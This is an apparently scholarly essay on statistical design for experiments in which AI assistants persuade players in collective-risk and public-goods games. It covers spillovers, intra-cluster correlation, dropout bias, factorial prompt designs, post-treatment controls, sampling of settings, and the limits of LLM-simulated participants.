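The total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the spillover. An experiment that persuaded either everyone or nobody would measure only this total, 5.4 − 6.3 = −0.9. Møller and colleagues used this kind of design, and Baird and colleagues point out that it can't identify spillovers.

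In a collective-risk game, spillovers could also go the other way, if unpersuaded players gave more to make up for the tokens that persuaded players withheld. Selfish advice might be profitable for a player if nobody else received it. Based on the published averages, if one player in a control group cut her contribution from 6.3 to 5.4 tokens and the others didn't change theirs, the average total would fall only from 31.5 to 30.6. If all five made the same cut, it would fall to 27. The harm that Møller and colleagues found may therefore depend on how many members of a group use the same assistant.

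Because of the threshold, the spillover could be close to zero with one persuaded player and large with three. Researchers would need to test several shares of persuaded players to find out where the spillover begins. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) develops tests for how the spillover changes as the treated share rises.

Two-stage assignment lets researchers decide how many groups to run with each share of persuaded players. If they instead tossed a coin for each player, only one in 32 groups of five would have no persuaded players and only one in 32 would have five, so comparisons involving those groups would be very imprecise.

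Varying the treated share provides extra information, but Baird and colleagues show that it also makes the simple difference between treated and untreated groups harder to detect. Suppose researchers have 102 games and, as assumed earlier, the standard deviation between games is 1.5 tokens. If they persuade everyone in half the games and nobody in the other half, the difference has a standard error of 0.30 tokens. If they move a third of the games to a condition with two persuaded players, the standard error of the original comparison rises to 0.36.

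Researchers already use two-stage assignment to study behaviour outside the laboratory. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that first randomised the share of households in each village that would receive the intervention, then chose the households at random. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) reports convincing evidence of spillovers from a large programme to improve attendance.

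### An assistant for one player of two

*The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs in which only one player had an AI assistant. The study recruited 570 people and analysed data from 484. Each pair played once, either a prisoners' dilemma or a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on the other to share a gain. The assistant, Meta's Llama 3 8B, gave advice on request and was not instructed to promote cooperation or selfishness. Both players knew who had it.

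The assistant did not significantly change cooperation in either game. But each condition of the prisoners' dilemma had only about 50 pairs, so the experiment could have missed fairly large effects. The cooperation rate of players whose opponent had the assistant differed from that of matching control players by 2 percentage points. This difference estimates the spillover, and its 95% margin of error, calculated from the published figures, is about ±19 points. The assisted players' own cooperation rate differed from the control by 20 points, which was also not significant.

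Shen and colleagues emphasise that unassisted players saw assisted opponents as less warm and more competitive, but the evidence about warmth is doubtful. In the trust game, first movers gave partners who had the assistant an average warmth rating of 0.47, while those partners gave the first movers 0.65. In the control condition, where nobody had an assistant, the ratings were 0.50 and 0.68. The gap was 0.18 in both conditions, so it probably came from the players' roles. A first mover can lose everything if her partner betrays her trust, which may explain why she rates the partner as colder.

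Because the players decided only once, this experiment measures how people react to knowing that someone else has an AI, not how they react to the results of its advice. It also had no pairs in which both players had the assistant, so it can't show whether the assistant's effect depends on the other player having one too.

### How much evidence a group provides

Players in the same group see the same totals, so their contributions tend to rise and fall together. If a group loses confidence after a failure, five low contributions are not five independent pieces of evidence about the model. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. Baird and colleagues define it as

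ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ² is the variance that members of a group share and σ² is the variance that is particular to each person.

To see the consequences, let v be the total variance of one player's contribution. The sum of m contributions from one group has variance mv + m(m − 1)ρv, because each pair of players adds a shared part. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the group's average:

(v / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

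If the players were independent, it would be v/m. The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. Dividing the number of players by the design effect gives the number of independent players who would provide the same information.

Møller and colleagues analysed 1,283 players in 307 games, an average of 4.18 per game, with about 210 players in a typical arm. They did not publish ρ, so the next table uses several assumed values.

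| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Independent players equivalent to 210 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 210 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 159 |
| 0.2 | 1.64 | 128 |
| 0.4 | 2.27 | 92 |
| 1 | 4.18 | 50 |

If ρ is 0.2, standard errors are 28% larger than they would be for independent players. A result that appears to be 2.2 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03) when players are treated as independent would then be only 1.7 standard errors from zero (p = 0.09).

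The correlation between group members' choices should be close to zero in the first round and can grow once players begin to respond to the same totals. A test that treats players as independent is therefore fairly reliable for the first round but may increasingly understate the uncertainty in later rounds.

Møller and colleagues do not mention clustering. They chose the Mann-Whitney test for contributions because each value is a whole number from 0 to 10. Such a value describes one player's decision, not a group's average, so they probably treated players as independent. Their test of group success in a single round doesn't have this problem, because each group counts once. A simple solution for contributions is to average them within each group and compare the averages.

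A small experiment can easily miss a real spillover, so failing to find one is weak grounds for treating players as independent. Using a spillover test to decide how to test for direct effects also affects the validity of the second test. *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) develops tests of direct effects that account for the earlier spillover test.

Clustering is less of a problem when researchers compare players within the same group. Anything that raises or lowers the whole group's contributions cancels out, so the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ instead of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.2 and m = 4.18 players per group, these factors are 0.80 and 1.64. If researchers persuaded about half of each group, their estimate of the direct effect would therefore have roughly half the variance of one from comparing whole groups with the same number of players.

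### Players missing from the analysis

The control arm kept a larger share of its players than the other arms did. The next table gives the share for each arm, assuming that every room began with five players. These shares are calculated from the published counts, not taken from dropout rates reported by Møller and colleagues.

| Arm | If every room began with five | Players analysed | Share analysed |
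|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 260 | 241 | 93% |
| Static message | 255 | 207 | 81% |
| Cooperative AI, generic | 250 | 217 | 87% |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 260 | 199 | 77% |
| Selfish AI, generic | 250 | 206 | 82% |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 260 | 213 | 82% |

The published game counts for the two cooperative arms may be swapped. If so, the shares for those arms become 83% and 80%. The table also leaves out any games that the researchers discarded.

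The researchers' filtering may explain much of the difference, because a player who has to pledge, read or chat, and then confirm has more chances to be inactive than one who makes a single choice. Whether players left early or the researchers removed them after the game matters for spillovers, because players who left no longer affected the group, while those removed afterwards had already contributed to the totals that the others saw.

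Either kind of loss could bias the comparison with the control. Suppose the missing players in every arm would have given 5.5 tokens. Including them would lower the control average from 6.30 to 6.24 and the personalised cooperative average from 6.57 to 6.32. The cooperative effect would shrink from 0.27 tokens to 0.08, because the cooperative arm lost more of these low contributors than the control did. The personalised selfish effect would change much less, from 0.89 to 0.82. The bias could also go the other way if the people who left the cooperative arm were generous players who found the chat annoying.

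Dropout also changes the game slightly, even though the researchers kept the threshold at 6 tokens per player. In a group of five, making up the shortfall is at least as profitable as giving nothing when the other players give an average of 5.5 tokens or more. That minimum average falls to 5.33 with four players and 5 with three. A player in a smaller group therefore has a financial reason to make up the shortfall even when the others give less on average, and the arms with more dropout may have had more of these groups.

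A control arm with a second chance to decide would reduce these problems too. Researchers should also report how many people entered each arm, when each person left, and how many people they excluded and why. Later dropout would not affect a first-round analysis that included everyone who made a first contribution. For later rounds, researchers could recalculate the effects with low and high guesses for the missing contributions to see which conclusions still hold.

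## What can a factorial design not identify, however large it is?

With ten times as many players and no dropout, Møller and colleagues could have measured the effect of each prompt very precisely. They still could not have determined which part of the messages changed players' contributions, or whether the same prompts would work in another game or with another model. Whether researchers can answer these questions depends on what they vary, so a larger sample doesn't help.

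### Random prompts and non-random text

The experiment randomly assigned a prompt to each group. The model then wrote the messages, partly in response to what each player said. Comparing two arms therefore measures the effect of the prompt, including everything the model did because of it. It doesn't measure the effect of guilt, facts or message length, because the experiment didn't randomly assign those.

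The prompts also asked for several things at once. For example, the personalised strategy for cooperative players combined appeals to duty, fairness, leadership and guilt. If one of these players gave another token, any of them could be the reason.

An analyst might try to find out by marking which messages appeal to guilt and comparing the players who received them with those who did not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mentioning the 80% risk raises contributions by 0.4 tokens and guilt has no effect. If 80% of the guilt messages also mention the risk, but only 30% of the others do, players who received guilt messages will give more by

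0.4 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2 tokens.

Guilt appears to work, although the whole difference comes from the risk. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise.

Guilt is an example of a latent treatment, a feature of a text that researchers don't assign separately from the rest of the text. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, set out when an analyst can estimate the effect of such a feature from randomly assigned texts. She has to measure every other feature that influences the outcome and tends to occur with that feature. Here, she would label mentions of risk as well as guilt, then compare messages that differ in guilt but not in risk. An unlabeled feature can still bias the result.

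*Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) proposes a way to rely less on labels. A language model generates the texts, and researchers record its internal representation, the numbers from which it produces each text. They can then use these numbers to adjust for other features without naming them. The method requires a model whose internal representation researchers can read and a feature of interest that is separable from the rest. If the model never appealed to guilt without also mentioning the group, there would be no messages to compare.

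Both methods start from texts that readers receive at random, but in a conversation the model can choose its messages based on what the player writes. If a player writes that she doesn't trust the others, the model may stop appealing to fairness and start presenting her contribution as insurance. The players who hear about insurance are then the distrustful ones, and they may give less because of their distrust. Researchers could show new players messages picked at random from earlier chats, but this would test static messages instead of conversations.

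### Assigning strategies

Researchers can learn more by making each suggestion in the prompt a factor. The personalised prompt for cooperative players contains seven suggestions, and a program could include or omit each one at random for each player. The experiment doesn't need many players for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible prompts, because researchers estimate a suggestion's main effect by comparing the half of the players whose prompt included it with the half whose prompt did not.

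With about 2,200 players, such an experiment would have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.3 tokens for each of the seven suggestions. This assumes that researchers analyze only first-round contributions and that these have a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens across individuals. If none of the suggestions worked, there would be a 30% chance that at least one of the seven tests was significant, so researchers should correct for the number of tests.

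However large it is, a factorial design that randomizes instructions estimates the effect of telling a model to use a tactic, not the effect of the tactic itself. A model may ignore a suggestion to use guilt, or use guilt without one. Suppose it appeals to guilt in 70% of chats with the suggestion and 20% without it, and the suggestion raises contributions by 0.15 tokens. Dividing 0.15 by the 50-percentage-point difference gives 0.30 tokens as the effect of appealing to guilt. This is correct only if the suggestion changed nothing else that affects contributions, but a model trying to use guilt might also write longer messages or ask for more tokens. Similarly, the 2.29 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found in political conversations are the effect of telling a model to focus on facts, not the effect of the facts.

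In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) assigned whole strategies in two preregistered experiments with American participants, one about immigration (1,862 people) and one about teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). In each, GPT-4 argued against the participant's opinion in one of four ways.

| Strategy | Model had the participant's background | Format |
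|---|---|---|
| Generic message | No | One message |
| Tailored message | Yes | One message |
| Direct persuasion | Yes | Six-turn chat |
| Motivational interview | Yes | Six-turn chat |

In a motivational interview, the model asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change their minds. One control group read a message and the other had a six-turn chat about board games. Argyle and colleagues combined the two groups because their results did not differ.

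The first three strategies in the table worked about equally well, and the interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected the strategies to become more persuasive from top to bottom. The strategies generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the controls, but the interview had no significant effect on immigration attitudes.

Argyle and colleagues also checked whether the strategies differed in unintended ways. They had a language model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, then mapped the summaries by similarity of meaning. The summaries from different strategies overlapped, while the full texts formed separate clusters. This suggests that the texts made much the same arguments in different ways, although one-sentence summaries would not show differences in tone or emphasis.

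Even so, the four strategies don't fully separate the effect of tailoring from that of conversation. Comparing the two single messages isolates tailoring, but the model had the participant's background in every chat. Comparing direct persuasion with the tailored message holds the background constant, but the direct persuasion prompt also listed persuasion tactics. If the chat had been more persuasive, those tactics could have been the reason.

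The experiments also could have missed modest differences between the strategies. According to Argyle and colleagues, they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, or 38% to 60% of the strategies' typical effect. The experiments were therefore sensitive enough to cast doubt on a large advantage for tailoring or conversation, but not to detect one as small as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for personalisation.

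### Controlling for what happens after assignment

Another way to look for the reason a treatment worked is to add more variables to a regression. For later rounds, Møller and colleagues modelled a player's contribution as

contribution = constant + SVO class + group size + previous success + previous contribution + change in pledge + number of interactions + arm + error,

with a coefficient for each variable. Only SVO class and the arm were fixed before the game started. The rest are post-treatment variables, which the treatment may have changed. Even group size is one, because players dropped out at different rates in different arms.

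Including such variables can hide a treatment's effect or create a false one. The change in pledge is the clearest case, because

final contribution = first pledge + change in pledge.

Suppose players in the AI arm make the same first pledges on average as control players contribute. The model then raises their contributions by 0.5 tokens on average, by amounts that vary between players and are unrelated to their first pledges. The regression will give the change in pledge a coefficient of 1 and the AI arm a coefficient of 0, because the model's whole effect is in the change, which the regression holds constant.

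Møller and colleagues also fitted regressions with the change in pledge as the outcome, which avoids this problem. But those regressions still include the number of interactions, which is zero for everyone in the control arm. The coefficient for the AI arm therefore estimates the difference between control players and players in the AI arm who never interacted with the model. This comparison is strange for a study of conversation, and it isn't randomized, because players chose whether to write.

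Controlling for whether the group met the previous threshold causes a subtler problem. In an invented example, an experiment has 100 control groups and 100 groups with a cooperative model. In each arm, half the groups are willing and give 7 tokens per player in the second round, while the other half are reluctant and give 5. The model affects only the first round, when 25 reluctant groups meet the threshold only because of its help.

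| Result in the first round | Control: average in the second round | AI: average in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7.00 (50 willing groups) | 6.33 (50 willing, 25 reluctant) |
| Failure | 5.00 (50 reluctant groups) | 5.00 (25 reluctant groups) |
| All groups | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The model has no effect in the second round, since both arms average 6 tokens. But a regression that controls for earlier success would estimate that the model lowers second-round contributions by 0.43 tokens. The regression compares successful groups across arms, and the successful groups in the model's arm include reluctant ones that succeeded only because the model helped them earlier.

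These problems do not affect the main results of Møller and colleagues, which come from direct comparisons between the arms. The regressions can still help predict who will contribute more, but their coefficients do not estimate the treatments' effects.

### Long conversations and willing players

Møller and colleagues write that interaction length affects contributions, but they did not assign the lengths, so the association could be misleading.

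Suppose 100 players talk to a cooperative model. Half are willing players who would have given 7 tokens without a chat, and half are reluctant players who would have given 5. A chat of any length raises a player's contribution by 0.3 tokens. Willing players enjoy discussing the game, so 40 of the 50 have a long chat, compared with 10 of the 50 reluctant players.

| Length of chat | Willing players | Reluctant players | Average contribution |
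|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40, giving 7.3 | 10, giving 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Short | 10, giving 7.3 | 40, giving 5.3 | 5.7 |

Players with long chats give 1.2 tokens more than players with short chats, although chat length has no effect on contributions. A control group with the same mix of players would average 6 tokens. Compared with that group, long chats appear to raise contributions by 0.9 tokens and short chats to lower them by 0.3, but the true effect of each is an increase of 0.3.

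Measuring the change in each player's pledge would solve the problem in this example, because everyone's pledge rises by 0.3. But willing players may also be easier to persuade. If a chat of any length raises their contributions by 0.5 tokens and those of reluctant players by 0.1, the average change is 0.42 tokens after long chats and 0.18 after short ones, so long chats again look more than twice as effective.

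The bias could also go the other way. If a model keeps arguing with players who refuse to give more, the longest chats will be with the most stubborn players, and long chats will look less effective than they are.

Researchers could measure the effect of conversation length by assigning it at random, for example two turns for half the players and six for the rest. They would have to compare players by assigned length, including those who stopped early. Argyle and colleagues required exactly six turns in every chat, so length could not create this bias, but they could not learn whether two turns would have been enough.

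If the researchers randomly assigned the chat's length after the player made her first pledge, the length could not affect the pledge. They could then safely control for the pledge when comparing short and long chats, although it would be a post-treatment variable in a comparison with players who had no chat. Detecting a difference of 0.2 tokens between short and long chats with 80% power would require about 2,450 players per arm in the first round, again assuming a standard deviation of 2.5 tokens. If the first pledge explained half the variation in final contributions, controlling for it would reduce this to about 1,225.

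Random assignment would show whether a longer chat is more persuasive, which is what someone designing an assistant needs to know, but it would not show why. A six-turn chat contains more arguments than a two-turn chat, gives players more time to think and makes the model harder to ignore. Researchers could hold the time constant by having players with short chats wait before deciding, but they would find it harder to separate the number of arguments from the number of turns.

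### One game, one group size and one model

Applying the results elsewhere adds a different kind of uncertainty. Møller and colleagues tested one game with groups of five, and they don't report using more than one language model. We can't tell from their data how much the effects would vary with a different threshold, a larger group or another model.

A simple formula shows why more players would not help. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between settings, and SE the standard error of the estimate in the setting that researchers tested. If another setting is drawn from the same range, the margin of error for predicting its effect is

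1.96 × √(2τ² + SE²).

The variance τ² appears twice because both the tested setting and the new one can differ from the average.

The two cooperative models raised contributions by an average of 0.30 tokens. If the standard deviation between games is 1.5 tokens, as assumed earlier, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.26. If τ were 0.3, the margin of error for a new setting would be ±0.97 tokens. An infinitely large experiment would reduce the standard error to zero, but the margin would still be ±0.83. And τ = 0.3 is only an assumption, because one setting isn't enough to estimate the variation between settings.

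Comparing two settings can show that persuasion varies between them, but may not show why. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 persuaded people with liberal opinions more successfully on education than on immigration. The two topics differ in many ways, so the researchers could not tell whether GPT-4's arguments were better on education or people's opinions were less fixed.

### Sampling settings

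*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) sampled hundreds of settings instead of choosing one. It studied punishment rather than persuasion. Players could pay to reduce another player's earnings in some games but not in others.

The researchers varied 14 parameters of the game, including group size (2 to 20 players), length (1 to 30 rounds), the return on each token, whether players could chat and whether they could punish. 7,100 participants played under 360 conditions. The conditions formed 180 pairs, each with one game that allowed punishment and an otherwise identical game that did not.

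The researchers ran the experiment in two waves. In the first, they looked for patterns by spreading 160 pairs evenly over the possible combinations and running each game once. In the second, they picked 20 new pairs at random and ran each game 8 to 12 times to check whether those patterns could predict new results.

Punishment increased contributions from 73% to 80% of players' tokens in the first wave, and from 74% to 82% in the second. But punishing reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the punished, so higher contributions did not always leave groups better off. Alsobay and colleagues measured earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. On average, punishment lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second. The effect ranged from a 44% loss in one setting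 of the second wave to a 29% gain in another.

Those extremes exaggerate how much the true effect varies, because some settings produced unusually high or low results by chance. The researchers estimate that real differences between settings account for only 34% to 37% of the variation in the measured effects. These differences are still large enough to make a result from any single setting a poor guide to the others.

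A statistical model fitted to the first wave explained 53% of the variation in group earnings under punishment in the second wave. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%, and the average forecast of 500 members of the public explained 5%. The model's advantage over the academics is uncertain because there were only 20 new settings, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

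Whether players could chat was by far the most useful parameter for prediction. It also changed the effects of other parameters. For example, longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. A researcher who varied game length only in games without chat would have concluded that length did not matter.

The design would also suit studies of persuasion. Researchers could vary the threshold, the risk, the group size, the number of rounds and the language model, then run each setting with and without persuasion. Varying the model matters because results from one may not carry over to others. In the quiz experiments by Liu and colleagues, for example, truthful persuasion raised accuracy more with Claude 3.5 Sonnet than with DeepSeek v3, although the questions also differed somewhat.

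Sampling settings need not take more games. With k settings and m pairs of games in each, the variance of the average effect across settings is

τ²/k + 2s²/(km),

where s is the standard deviation between games in the same setting. If the total number of pairs, km, is fixed, adding settings reduces the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The next table uses 150 pairs of games, s = 1.5 and τ = 0.3.

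| Settings | Pairs of games in each | Standard error of the average effect (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 150 | 1 | 0.17 |

Researchers who ran all 150 pairs in one setting would report a standard error of 0.17, because they could not measure the variation between settings. The correct standard error for the average over all settings would be twice as large. Most of the improvement from adding settings comes with the first few, so even a team that could manage only five would learn much more about how widely its result applies.

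A design with one pair per setting provides almost no information about any particular setting. The estimate from a single pair has a standard error of about 2.1 tokens, so researchers must combine many pairs to find patterns. That is why Alsobay and colleagues repeated each game in their second wave.

The experiment also leaves out some variation that matters for persuasion. None of the 14 parameters was a threshold. All the participants came from two online platforms, so the results do not show how the effect of punishment differs between populations.

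### Simulated participants

Recruiting thousands of people for hundreds of settings is expensive. Language models can play the participants for much less, with a persuasive model talking to simulated people instead of real ones. This is useful only if simulated people respond to persuasion as real people do.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (*AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, 2025) tested this with messages meant to encourage environmentally friendly behaviour. They recruited about 1,200 Americans and created two artificial groups of about the same size. The "simulated" participants were language models given the real participants' demographic details and traits, while the "synthetic" ones had invented profiles.

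All three groups went through the same 3 × 4 factorial experiment. Participants read a static statement, talked to a standard chatbot or talked to one that first asked about their lives and views. In each format, the model used one of four strategies: it appealed to people's future selves, appealed to their morals, suggested specific actions or chose its own approach.

The next table shows some of the average changes that Doudkin and colleagues report, as a percentage of each scale.

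| Outcome | Real people | Simulated | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for climate policy | +1.4 | +5.0 | +10.1 |
| Intention to act | +0.7 | +10.7 | +18.7 |
| Sustainable consumption | +1.7 | +13.9 | +24.6 |
| Reported use of single-use plastic | +0.1 | −20.9 | −16.6 |

Real people hardly changed, while both artificial groups changed a lot. The last row shows how much plastic participants said they had already been using, which one short session could not have changed. Real participants gave nearly the same answer before and after, but the artificial ones lowered theirs, perhaps because a language model that has just read an environmental appeal tends to give the answer that sounds best.

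Researchers can't correct for this by dividing every simulated effect by the same number, because the simulated change was about 4 times the human change for policy support, 8 times for consumption and 16 times for intentions. The published levels before and after the intervention imply somewhat different changes, probably because the later levels are adjusted estimates, but they show the same large gaps.

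Simulations that exaggerate effects could still be useful if they identified the best strategies. Doudkin and colleagues used simulations this way when they tried seven strategies on 15,000 synthetic participants and kept the four that worked best. Those four had almost no effect on people. The researchers never tested the rejected strategies on people, so one of them might have worked better.

The synthetic participants also ranked the four remaining strategies differently than people did. Their average changes in reported plastic use had a correlation of −0.97 with people's. Because it is based on only four averages, this correlation is weak evidence that the simulation ranked the strategies backwards, but it gives no reason to trust the simulation's ranking.

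Simulated public-goods games give more encouraging results about the direction of effects. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) had copies of GPT-4o-mini play the game under three treatments that other researchers had already tested on people: changing the game's name, making contributions public, and giving players unequal starting sums. The models reproduced the direction of the human effects but often exaggerated their size.

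The model may have learned about those well-known experiments from its training data. To address this, Sreedhar and colleagues also tested two treatments that researchers had studied only in other games, and found the effects they expected. But there were no human results for these treatments in the public-goods game to compare with the model's.

Simulated players may also respond to the game differently than people do. Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 collective-risk games between language models, and four of the five models contributed about an equal share whether the risk of disaster was low or high. In the original experiment by Milinski and colleagues, half the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, and none did when it was 10%. A simulation with those four models would miss the effect of risk on cooperation, which is one of the best-known findings about how people play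 this game.

One of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave exactly its equal share in every round in 99.7% of cases. A group of such players contributes just enough to reach the target, so it fails if anyone gives less. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of the six players with a different model that often gave nothing in the last round, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. A simulated experiment could therefore greatly overstate how much damage a selfish adviser does by persuading a single player.

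The models' contributions also changed with the wording of the rules. Another model, Qwen3-235B, gave an average of 18.4 of its 40 units under the standard prompt. When the researchers removed two phrases that hinted at an equal split, its average rose to 34.7. Researchers running a simulated persuasion experiment could easily mistake an incidental difference between two prompts for the effect of an argument.

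Huynh and colleagues did not ask the models to imitate particular people, and nobody tried to persuade the models. Models with detailed human profiles might play more realistically. In the environmental study, profiles based on real participants brought most results closer to the human ones, but the remaining gap was much larger than the human effect.

Simulated players are better suited to testing the persuader than to predicting how people will respond. Before recruiting anyone, Møller and colleagues could have run their advisers with simulated players and read the transcripts. They might have noticed that the selfish model asked for larger changes than the cooperative one, and they could have checked whether either model described disaster as certain. Neither check requires simulated players to respond to persuasion as people do.
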